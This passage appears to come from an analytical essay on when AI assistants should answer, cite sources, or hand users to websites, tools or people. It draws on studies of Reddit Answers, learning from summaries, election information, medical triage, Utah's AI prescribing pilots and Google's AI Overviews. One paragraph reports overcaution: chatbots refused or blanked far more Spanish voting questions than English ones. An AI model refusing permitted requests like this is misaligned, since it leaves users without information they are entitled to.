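We can't tell from one dispute how often this happens, but there are reasons to expect it. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that people trust an answer more when it has citations, even if they don't check the citations. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) adds that users who don't know the topic may miss the faults in a generated answer.

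### Disputed questions and personal experience

For some questions, the user wants to see a range of answers. Someone thinking of leaving a job may want to read ten people's accounts and see where they disagree. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) measured what happens to such accounts in Reddit Answers, a feature that writes one reply from Reddit posts and comments. The reply quotes some of the comments and links to them.

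Goyal and colleagues took 10,000 questions from posts in 20 communities where people seek advice or support on matters such as debt, anxiety, law and parenting. They submitted each question to the system three times and collected the full discussions its replies drew on, which contained 14.68 million comments. They could then compare the comments the system used with those it left out from the same discussion.

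The selected comments were mostly ones that were already popular. The typical selected comment scored at the 91st percentile of its discussion, compared with the 45th for the typical unselected comment. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. Formal language raised a comment's chances of being selected, and language about personal experience lowered them, even after adjusting for popularity.

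The rewriting then removed most of the personal voice that was left. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments and 0.06% of the replies. Suppose a commenter wrote "I was drowsy for three weeks" and the assistant rewrote this as "drowsiness can last several weeks". The reply isn't false, but the reader can no longer tell that it is based on one person's experience.

The replies contained 17% more hedging words than the comments and fewer expressions of certainty, so the audit doesn't show that they mislead people about how certain the advice is. Popular comments may also be better advice, and it may be right to leave out a downvoted tip about stopping a medicine. Someone who reads the discussion on Reddit also sees the popular comments first, and the community's own votes favour formal language over personal experience. But they can scroll down to the other comments, which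 someone reading the reply would look for only if they knew the comments existed.

Asking the same question again could also produce an answer based on different people's posts. When Goyal and colleagues resubmitted questions about five hours later, the system drew on exactly the same posts 42% of the time for larger communities and 25% of the time for smaller ones. The reply hardly changed when the posts were the same, but nearly always changed when they were different. A user who asks only once can't see that the posts and the reply vary.

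General-purpose assistants hardly used these discussions. When Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of the questions to GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, only 18 of the 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit. Government and medical sites were much more common. Those sites suit a question about tax rules, but a person who wants to know what a diagnosis feels like from week to week won't find that there. Both models also removed most of the first-person language, so this loss isn't unique to Reddit's system. For requests about personal experience, a few links to well-chosen discussions are probably more useful than a summary of them.

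On debatable questions, good sources don't guarantee that an answer will mention the debate. Jin and colleagues compared nine systems on 20 such questions. GPT-5 had the best sources and covered the widest range of perspectives, but it scored only 0.38 for acknowledging that a dispute existed, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.72. With so few questions, these scores are rough. Even an answer that lists "both sides" can put a fringe view next to a well-supported one, as Shah and Bender point out. They say users need to know how widely people hold each view and what kind of source supports it. A list of links alone doesn't provide this information, though the publishers' names help.

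### Learning

Someone who wants to understand a subject may learn less from a correct and complete summary than from its sources. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from a chatbot's summaries or from web search, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used the chatbot reported shallower knowledge. The gap remained when both groups got the same core facts, so better information on the web can't explain it. Melumad and Yun attribute the gap to what people learn by finding sources and putting them together themselves.

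People's reports of their own knowledge are weak evidence, but those who used chatbot summaries also wrote worse advice. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who didn't know where the advice came from, found the advice based on chatbot summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

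Adding links to the summaries didn't close the gap. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, roughly 800 people took part in an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only about one in four clicked on any of them.

PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants were paid the same regardless of how good their advice was, so people with a real stake in the outcome might behave differently. The early experiments also used hypothetical situations, though the result held in later ones on topics that mattered to the participants. Even so, seven experiments with consistent results are better evidence than there is for any other mechanism discussed here.

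The finding matters only for users who want to learn, not for someone checking a museum's closing time. Melumad and Yun conclude that chatbots may be less useful than web search for learning how to do things, which complicates the earlier pairing of how-to requests with synthesized steps. Someone who has to calculate VAT once needs only the steps, but a bookkeeper who will do it every quarter may be better off working through the official guidance, perhaps with the assistant on hand for questions.

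### When the source is the worse choice

All of these arguments assume a good source that the user can and will read, but often there isn't one. The relevant law may run to a hundred pages, or the paper may require a subscription. For a tenant who can't read the language of the statute, s is close to 0, and the threshold falls from 0.88 to 0.80. It doesn't fall further because a wrong deadline does as much harm as before.

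Many users won't open the source. If reading the statute is worth 0.8 to those who do, and only a quarter of users do, the link is worth 0.2 on average. The real figure is probably higher, because the people in Melumad and Yun's experiment already had a summary, and someone who gets only a link has more reason to click it. Quoting the relevant paragraph of the statute in the reply avoids much of this problem.

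Some answers aren't on any one page and have to be worked out from several. One government page may explain a grant and another the conditions of a visa, while neither mentions whether the grant breaks them. An assistant that reads both can work it out, as it did with the two film directors, but a user with two long documents may not manage to. Some experimental evidence also favours answers over links. Gholami and colleagues summarise earlier experiments as finding that people perceived gains in convenience or quality from language models, alongside the shallow learning and the risk of relying on them too much.

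The source may also be AI-generated. For *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and collected every page the assistants cited. They could extract the text of 19,154 pages, and a detection program classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

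The program flagged none of 200 texts written by people, but it missed nearly a third of the articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, so the true share of machine-written pages among those it could read is probably higher. The share among all cited pages could be lower, because more than a quarter yielded no text, and many of those were PDFs, a format that official bodies often use. Machine-written pages aren't necessarily bad, but an assistant that sends the user to one in order to defer to a source is only passing on another synthesized answer.

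An assistant may also find better pages than an ordinary search. Jin and colleagues graded 3,996 web sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions, on relevance, accuracy, neutrality, freshness, readability, and the standing of the author and publisher. GPT-5's sources scored 89.1 out of 100. Google's top five links came seventh with 79.9, and most of the other systems scored within a few points of that. Only 16% of GPT-5's sources appeared in the first five pages of Google's results.

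A language model did the grading, after calibration on 45 pages that two graduate students had marked. Its scores for single qualities differed from theirs by 0.4 to 0.9 points out of 5 on average, so the small gaps in the middle of the ranking mean little. One author works at Gensee, whose search tool came third. GPT-5's lead is large enough to take more seriously, and suggests that s depends a good deal on who picks the sources. If an assistant decides not to answer but has already found better pages than the first few search results, it should show the pages it would have cited.

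Provided that a readable source exists, the features below should raise s. The best-supported come first.

- The user wants to understand a subject or to advise someone else about it. Melumad and Yun's experiments support this directly, though their participants had little at stake.
- The user has to check the answer before relying on it. Worledge and colleagues' timings support this, but only for users who do check.
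- People disagree about the matter, or the user wants to hear from those who have been through it. The Reddit audit is strong evidence of what synthesis does to such accounts, but Goyal and colleagues didn't test whether readers then make worse decisions.
- The exact words have legal or medical force. The reasoning is sound, but the only evidence is a survey of preferences.
- The right answer depends on something about the user that the request leaves out. This rests on examples such as the advice nurse, and a clarifying question may work as well as a source.
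- The facts may change before the user acts. This rests on reasoning alone.

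## When should the user be passed to a website, a tool or a person?

A tenant who has read the statute may still need a claim form, an adviser or a hearing to get the deposit back. An assistant that provides only the statute leaves the tenant to find these. The value of handing the user on, h, depends heavily on where the assistant sends them.

### Buying through the assistant or on the seller's site

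Someone who has picked out a pair of boots can follow a link to the shop or have the assistant order them. In autumn 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let shoppers complete an order inside ChatGPT. It removed the feature on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* reports that checkout moved into merchants' own apps within ChatGPT or back to their websites.

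OpenAI tried again on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, a payment system for its agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on the user's behalf (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). At first only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use it. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and nearly 100 million people pay for it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Most people who shop in ChatGPT are therefore still passed to the merchant at the end.

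Google also completes purchases. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* describes a feature that lets the user specify an item, size, colour and budget, and can then buy it on the merchant's site when the price falls far enough. EMARKETER's *Google brings checkout to AI mode as it races rivals* reports that Google then announced purchases from eligible retailers inside AI Mode and its Gemini chatbot. By March 2026, Google's system let agents fill a cart with several items, update product details from the retailer's catalogue and keep a shopper's loyalty benefits, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Google Adds New Agentic Shopping Features as OpenAI Pivots* (2026).

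An agent can watch a price for weeks, which few shoppers would do themselves. But it can buy only from shops whose systems accept it. OpenAI warns that websites may block agents by accident and that fraud checks may not recognise their purchases. A small shop with the best price could be missing from the agent's options for either reason, or because the shop doesn't pay to take part.

Both companies ask before they spend the user's money. Google buys only after the user has confirmed the purchase and the shipping details. OpenAI requires a security check for every purchase and keeps the card details from the agent. These steps prevent unauthorised spending, but a user can still approve a purchase without knowing its terms. For example, the confirmation screen might show the boots, the price and the address but leave out a charge for returns that the buyer might have noticed on the shop's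 own page.

If something goes wrong, the buyer needs to know who will fix it. Under Instant Checkout, merchants stayed responsible for shipping, customer service and returns, while the payment company Stripe processed disputed charges, according to Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout*. Buyers who use ChatGPT Wallet keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Those protections should cover boots that never arrive, but it is less clear what happens if the agent orders the wrong size, because the shop has delivered what the agent ordered.

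Completing the purchase inside the assistant makes most sense when the user has already specified the item and a mistake is easy to undo, as with a repeat order of printer ink. For a non-refundable flight, following a link takes the user a few minutes but lets them read the terms before paying. OpenAI similarly sends users to OpenTable for restaurant bookings that require a credit card.

### Sending voters to the election office

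Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews. Researchers took common questions about 63 close races word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

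On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the web version, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

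Under the earlier decision rule, these differences can change whether a chatbot should answer. Suppose a right answer about a deadline is worth 1, a misleading one −4 and a harmless slip 0. Suppose also that the election office's page is worth 0.6, because the voter has to find the date on it. At the average error rates, answering is worth 0.861 − (0.059 × 4), or about 0.63, barely better than the page. If the same proportion of each chatbot's errors were misleading, ChatGPT's answers would be worth about 0.73 and Claude's about 0.10, so ChatGPT should answer and Claude should send the voter to the election office.

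Some voting questions should go to the election office however accurate the assistant is. Only official records show whether a particular person is registered. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that polling locations, mail ballot procedures and lists of candidates can vary by state, county and precinct, and change with every election.

Chatbots handle addresses badly. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots with addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides they produced. The chatbots failed to identify the address's congressional district 48% of the time. For one address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a Senate race that did not exist. An official lookup tool that takes the voter's address is a much better place to send them than a general page about voting.

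Searching the web more often does not solve this. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced a partnership to display voting information from Democracy Works. Schaul and Duncan still found significant errors, often because a chatbot had cited a website that contained wrong information and seemed to be partly AI-generated. For voting rules, an assistant would do better to search only official sites and quote them.

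Accuracy may already be good enough for some questions. In follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, the error rates of two models had dropped to zero, CyberScoop reports. The same models linked to a state election website less than 40% of the time, and ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor in 88.9% of attempts. Results depend a good deal on what the tester counts. A study reported in September in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Even an assistant that gets every deadline right should include the official link, since a court can change the rules the day before an election.

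Companies have promised such links but not provided them reliably. In January 2024 OpenAI pledged to direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org. None of the GPT-4 responses collected for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* mentioned the site.

An assistant can also be too reluctant to answer. When researchers asked the same voting questions in English and Spanish, 32% of the Spanish responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% of the English ones. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish. If the official page is only in English, the assistant should translate the relevant sentence and link to the original, so that an election official or a bilingual relative can check the translation.

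### Deciding who needs a doctor

*Triage* means deciding how urgently someone needs care. An assistant does triage whenever it tells a user to rest, book an appointment or call an ambulance.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots help people decide what medical care to seek. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

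When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without an assigned chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

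Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information in 16. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but they mentioned 2.21 possible conditions on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Many users then left the correct one out of their final answer.

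The wording of a message could also change the advice completely. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models are old, and people acting out a scenario may describe it less well than people who are really in pain. Newer models may ask better questions. But more knowledge alone would not fix the problem, since even these models could provide far more than their users got out of them. An assistant should ask about danger signs before it recommends anything, and its recommendation should start with one clear instruction.

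In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool without users. They gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and compared its 960 responses with the judgement of three physicians. The tool did well on moderately urgent cases. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies and too much in 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

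epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the tool recognised well-known emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and of approaching respiratory failure. When a description played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were almost twelve times as high. This weakness is serious because the participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, with or without a chatbot.

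### Too many referrals or too few?

An assistant can avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to hospital, so the share of missed emergencies means little without the share of unnecessary referrals. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms, of whom 20 have an emergency and 980 have nothing urgent. At ChatGPT Health's error rates, about 10 of the 20 people with an emergency would get advice that is not urgent enough, and about 640 of the other 980 would be sent for more care than they need. A missed emergency would have to be more than 60 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral for the missed emergencies to do more harm in total.

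That is easy to believe for ketoacidosis. Many of the unnecessary referrals may also be only slightly too urgent. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes the 65% as people told to seek immediate care, but the physicians used a four-level scale, and rating a non-urgent case one level too high would also count as an error. An extra routine appointment does far less harm than an unnecessary night in an emergency department. Still, 640 extra appointments would make other patients wait longer, and people who are often sent to a doctor unnecessarily may start to ignore the advice.

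More caution in every case would catch some of the missed emergencies but also increase unnecessary referrals. ChatGPT Health recommended the middle levels too often, so it needs to get better at recognizing the most and least urgent cases. DHInsights reports one case in which its explanation described the danger of respiratory failure but it still advised waiting. A separate check could compare the explanation with the advice and send the user to emergency care if the explanation names a danger sign. This might catch some emergencies without adding referrals for people who have no such signs, though it needs testing.

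The same system's suicide alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones. To avoid missing a referral, the assistant should show a crisis number even at a fairly low level of suspicion, because the number takes seconds to read and doesn't stop the assistant from continuing to talk. It should keep more forceful steps, such as urging the user to call an ambulance, for signs of immediate danger.

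### Making sure the user gets help

The earlier formula for the value of a hand-off assumed that the user gets through. Let r be the probability that they do. If q is again the chance that the adviser is right and k the cost of waiting and explaining, then:

h = r × (qb − (1 − q)c) − k

In the tenant's case, handing off to an adviser who was right 98% of the time was worth 0.7. If only 60% of callers reach an adviser, that falls to (0.6 × 0.9) − 0.2, or 0.34. Pointing to the statute is worth 0.4, so the assistant should show the statute first and give the phone number as a second option.

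The website, tool or person has to be able to help this particular user. In one conversation reported by Bean and colleagues, a model gave someone in the UK part of a US phone number and then recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. An assistant that doesn't know the user's country should ask, but in an emergency it should immediately tell the user to call the local emergency number and sort out the details afterwards. For less urgent matters, it should check opening hours, because a legal advice line that opens on Monday morning can't help someone who has a hearing at that time.

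Users with legal questions need a person mainly when someone has to act for them or judge disputed facts. A tenant can look up the deposit deadline, but one facing eviction may need someone to file a response or represent them in court, which the assistant can't do. It should mention legal help early in the conversation, because every day spent discussing the law leaves an adviser less time to prepare.

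Customer service has the same problem of timing. An Air Canada employee who knew the bereavement policy could have corrected the chatbot's mistake before Jake Moffatt flew, when he still had other options. A company's assistant should pass customers to a person before they spend money expecting an exception or a refund. That person should be able to approve the request, since an agent who can only read out the policy just makes the customer wait longer.

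The user shouldn't have to start again with the new person. A useful summary for a nurse includes when the symptoms began, what the user has taken and which danger signs the assistant has already ruled out. For the airline, it includes the booking number and what the chatbot promised. Since people often leave things out of their first message, the assistant should show them the summary before sending it, so they can correct it and remove anything private.

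After a handoff, someone needs to check whether the user reached the website, tool or person. A shop can confirm an order automatically. A general assistant usually can't see whether the user called a clinic, but it can ask when they next write and suggest another option if nobody answered. In an emergency it can't rely on a later message, so it should ask straight away whether the user can make the call or has someone nearby who can.

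### Loosening human review by steps

Handing every case to a person is safest only if enough people are available. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla Health, the company behind the system, argues that dermatologists' time is better spent on melanoma than on basic acne (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

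In a Utah pilot, an AI system proposes an acne treatment after the patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). For other patients, human review decreases over the pilot's three stages (ABC News, 2026, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*).

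| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100, over at least four weeks | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500, over at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

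This design has most of the features of a good hand-off. Patients can message a physician at any time at no extra cost, and they check in every week, so the company can pass those who aren't improving to a clinician. They also have some recourse, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. The agreement also limits the patient data that the company can share with pharmacies and treating providers to what the prescription or the care requires.

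The stages include few patients for what they are meant to show. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. If none of the first 500 does, that limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for a skin cream, which rarely causes serious harm. For a heart medicine, a risk of one in 200 could be far too high, so the same stages would need many more patients.

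The test of agreement is also loose, because if physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Agreement shows that the physicians would have accepted the same treatment, but not that it clears the patient's skin. The weekly check-ins are better evidence of whether the treatment works.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, uses similar steps. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately prevents an overall average from hiding one dangerous class. Even so, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the programme. Public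 Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The state later approved three more health pilots that could end in care without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

The objection has some merit in the acne pilot's third stage. Physicians will review every escalation, so they can spot patients the system passed on unnecessarily. If the system fails to pass on a patient it should have, they will find out only through a side effect, a complaint or the 10% sample. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. The sample of 100 would contain one wrong prescription on average, and in more than a third of months it would contain none. A larger sample for unusual cases would help, as would a rule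 that returns the system to stage two if disagreements rise above 5%.

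## What rules do deployed systems follow?

Nolla's agreement with Utah specifies how many patients the acne system must treat, and how often physicians must agree with it, before the state allows lighter review. Google explains only in general terms when Search should write an answer, but researchers have measured how often it does. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents on how their chat assistants should behave, but there is much less evidence on whether the assistants follow them when choosing between answering and sending the user elsewhere.

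### Google's stated rules

In its March 2025 document, Google gives two conditions for showing an AI Overview. The summary should add something to ordinary results, and Google's systems should have high confidence in its quality. A typical case is a user who wants to quickly understand information from several sources. The conditions resemble the decision rule described earlier, since the first compares an answer with the alternative and the second concerns the chance that the answer is good. But Google gives no figures for either, so outsiders cannot work out its threshold.

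Google also tries not to show summaries for "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics". They may not appear for current events and breaking stories, where facts can change within minutes. Google limits them for what it calls data voids, which are searches on which the web has little good material, often because the query is unusual or nonsensical.

Google allows summaries for health questions, which belong to a class it calls "Your Money or Your Life". It says that it holds supporting sources for this class to a higher standard, and that for many of these queries the summary will also include advice on when to consult an expert.

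AI Mode answers far more queries than AI Overviews do, but it should generally show web results instead if Google isn't confident that a generated response would be helpful and of good quality. It should also show web results, where appropriate, when a search suggests that someone is at risk of self-harm. Google says it is training the model to add a hyperlink when the user may want to finish a task on a website, such as booking tickets. Google also says that AI Mode should avoid responses that seem to take a position on a disputed topic.

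Two months later, Google published a new edition of the rules, *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025). By then it had turned AI Mode from an opt-in experiment into a tab in Search. Most of the text is the same, including the fallback to links. But Google removed the sentence about AI Overviews and breaking stories, and another that said AI Mode was more likely to fall back to links for current events. The new edition gives no reason. Google may have relaxed the rule or just stopped publishing it.

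### What changed in 2026

Google's more recent pages give less detail about when a summary appears. In early May 2026, Google's *AI features and your website* still told site owners that AI Overviews appear only when they are "additive to classic Search" and that they "often don't trigger". Later that month Google (2026) announced a new guide for site owners, which explains how a page can earn a place among the links but not when a summary appears. On its help page for users, Google keeps only the general test that generative AI should be "especially helpful" and doesn't mention confidence. It also advises people to check important information in more than one place and to ask several versions of a question. Google may still apply the older conditions internally.

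Google's May 2026 redesign of Search probably matters more than the wording of these pages. The new search box expands to hold long questions and suggests ways to phrase them. VentureBeat's *Google just redesigned the search box for the first time* describes this as coaching people to ask the detailed questions that AI Mode handles best. Users can also ask a follow-up question from within an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, which keeps the context of the original search. The first page still includes ordinary results. But AI Mode has the looser rules, so a user whose first search Google handles cautiously can be under those rules one question later.

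During 2026 Google also changed some links to promote websites and used others to send people to its own AI Mode. In early May, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced updates meant to help people find relevant websites and original content. In October, *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links* (Li, 2026) reported more prominent inline links. Between those dates, *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that some ordinary-looking links at the bottom of AI Overviews opened AI Mode instead of a website. Anyone who counts links to judge how much a summary directs readers to sources therefore has to check where each link goes.

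Google learns part of its policy from users' behaviour. Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Search, described the process in a CNN interview, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement*. The system tries an AI Overview on a type of question and checks whether people click on it, engage with it or value it. If they don't, it stops showing the summary and does the same for similar questions. Engage Web's *Google expert discusses decreasing use of AI Overviews* gives Stein's example of athletes' names. People searching for an athlete usually want photos or social media accounts, and they ignored the summaries, so Google stopped showing summaries for those searches.

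This is a sensible way to learn what users want, and it would soon show that people who type "pandora" don't want a paragraph about the company. But it is poor at finding errors, because a user who believes a false answer may engage with it as much as with a true one. Stein said that Google looks at many metrics, but he didn't list them. Some may catch such errors.

### How often summaries appear

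Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. On 7 and 8 December 2025 they ran 11,500 queries through a service that imitates a phone in Newark, New Jersey, and recorded the ordinary results and any AI Overview. They also put each query to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot model, with web search switched on. They later added time-sensitive queries, one set on trending topics and one on politicians.

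| Queries | Example | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Representative real searches | "public aid office locations" | 51.5% |
| Complex requests for explanation | "What determines if a phosphorylated protein is on or off?" | 94.6% |
| Questions about products | The best star lamp projector for a small room | 92% |
| Product comparisons | Star lamp projector or aurora projector | 88.2% |
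| General questions | "when was the first cell phone call made" | 86.2% |
| The same questions as keywords | "first cell phone call" | 76.5% |
| Local searches | "free rabies shot near Alicante, Spain" | 48.8% |
| Retail keywords | "star lamp projector galaxy" | 17.4% |
| Politicians | What a named politician is known for | 93.8% |
| Trending topics | "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" | 8.1% |

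The 5,000 real searches were labelled as informational, navigational or transactional. Informational searches led to a summary most often, and all three rates differed from one another by more than chance would explain. Calculated from the published test statistic, the association between intent and summaries is about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), so intent matters but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

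The product queries fit Google's first condition well. Someone who types the name of a lamp probably wants to see lamps for sale, and a summary adds little to the listings. But a user who asks which of two lamps is better wants a comparison, which no single listing provides. Stein's account of users who ignore unhelpful summaries would also predict this pattern.

Google was still cautious about news in practice, which fits the rule it had removed from its document seven months earlier. Only 4.8% of queries that had begun trending within the past five days had a summary, compared with 12.7% of older ones. Grossman and colleagues suggest that this may be a deliberate guardrail. The rule about data voids could also produce this pattern, because the web has more good pages about a story after a week.

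The effect of wording is harder to justify. When the researchers rewrote questions as keywords, the share that returned a summary fell by almost ten percentage points, although the user would have wanted the same fact. Longer queries were also more likely to return a summary. If Google's new search box encourages people to type full questions, more searches will return summaries even if the rules stay the same.

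All of the queries about politicians asked what a member of Congress or a losing candidate was known for, which is a request for a short biography. The 93.8% figure shows that Google doesn't count a politician's name as a "highly sensitive" topic, a term its document leaves undefined, but we can't tell from it how Google treats searches about abortion or taxes.

These rates come from two or three weeks in December 2025, before the redesign. Using a simulated phone hardly affected them, since 52.2% of real searches in a smaller desktop sample also had a summary. Grossman and colleagues didn't test AI Mode, so their study doesn't show whether it falls back to links, as Google says it does.

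### Disputed questions and breaking news

The benchmark also includes 1,000 debate questions, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?" Summaries were common for these questions, and 33.4% of the summaries opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's responses. The summaries or Gemini took a side on questions such as whether armies should use robots and whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming.

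When an AI Overview opens with "Yes" on a question of values, many readers will take that word as the verdict, even if the rest of the summary presents both sides. This doesn't strictly break a published rule, because Google's statement about avoiding positions on disputed topics concerns AI Mode. Google also warns that AI Mode's response may favour one view if most of the web does, but the web's majority is a weak reason to give a verdict on such a question. A summary could open with the main point of disagreement instead.

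For one of the trending queries, an AI Overview declared Jake Paul the winner of his fight with Anthony Joshua hours before it was due to start. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, reported that result. According to Google's document, AI Overviews show only information supported by high-quality results, and Google has made changes to keep satire out of them. A single case can't show how often such errors happen, but this one was easy to avoid, because any page with the time of the fight would have shown that nobody had won it yet.

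### Which pages the summaries use

An AI Overview's links usually differ from the ordinary results beneath it. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. The average between AI Overviews and ordinary results was 0.18, or roughly three shared pages when each list had about nine. AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped even less, at 0.11, although Google builds AI Overviews with a version of Gemini.

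The low overlap may still be consistent with Google's claim that top web results back up the summaries. Google may run several related searches for one query, and a page can rank near the top for one of those without appearing on the first page for the user's own words. Low overlap also doesn't show that the pages used in the summaries are worse. Google's ordinary results overlap even less with Bing's than with the summaries, on a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list.

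AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary search results for the same query to cite government and educational sites, or sites that block one of Google's AI crawlers. The first source listed came from one of the thousand most popular websites for 40.0% of queries, compared with 52.7% for ordinary results. Across all the sources listed, that gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points. The order matters because an AI Overview displays only three sources until the user clicks for more.

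Most large sites appeared less often in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, but google.com and youtube.com appeared more often. A video may well be the best source on how to replace a tap, but a google.com link that only leads to another Google page is harder to defend as deferring to sources. Grossman and colleagues counted these links but didn't judge whether each one suited its query.

For a tenant or a voter, the shortage of government sites is a greater concern, because these are often the primary sources. For queries about politicians, the summaries cited congress.gov less often than ordinary results did. They relied more on news organisations such as the *New York Times* and AP, which are reputable but not primary sources. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which covered about half of the sources, 11.4% of those in AI Overviews had medium or low credibility, only slightly more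 than the 10.6% in ordinary results.

The sources also changed when the researchers made trivial edits to the query, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", shortening "United States" to "U.S." or adding a question mark. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, AI Overviews scored 0.69 between two runs of an unchanged query and 0.49 between the original query and an edited one. For ordinary results, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.74. When the sources changed more, the text of the summary usually did too, so two people who type the same question slightly differently can read different answers.

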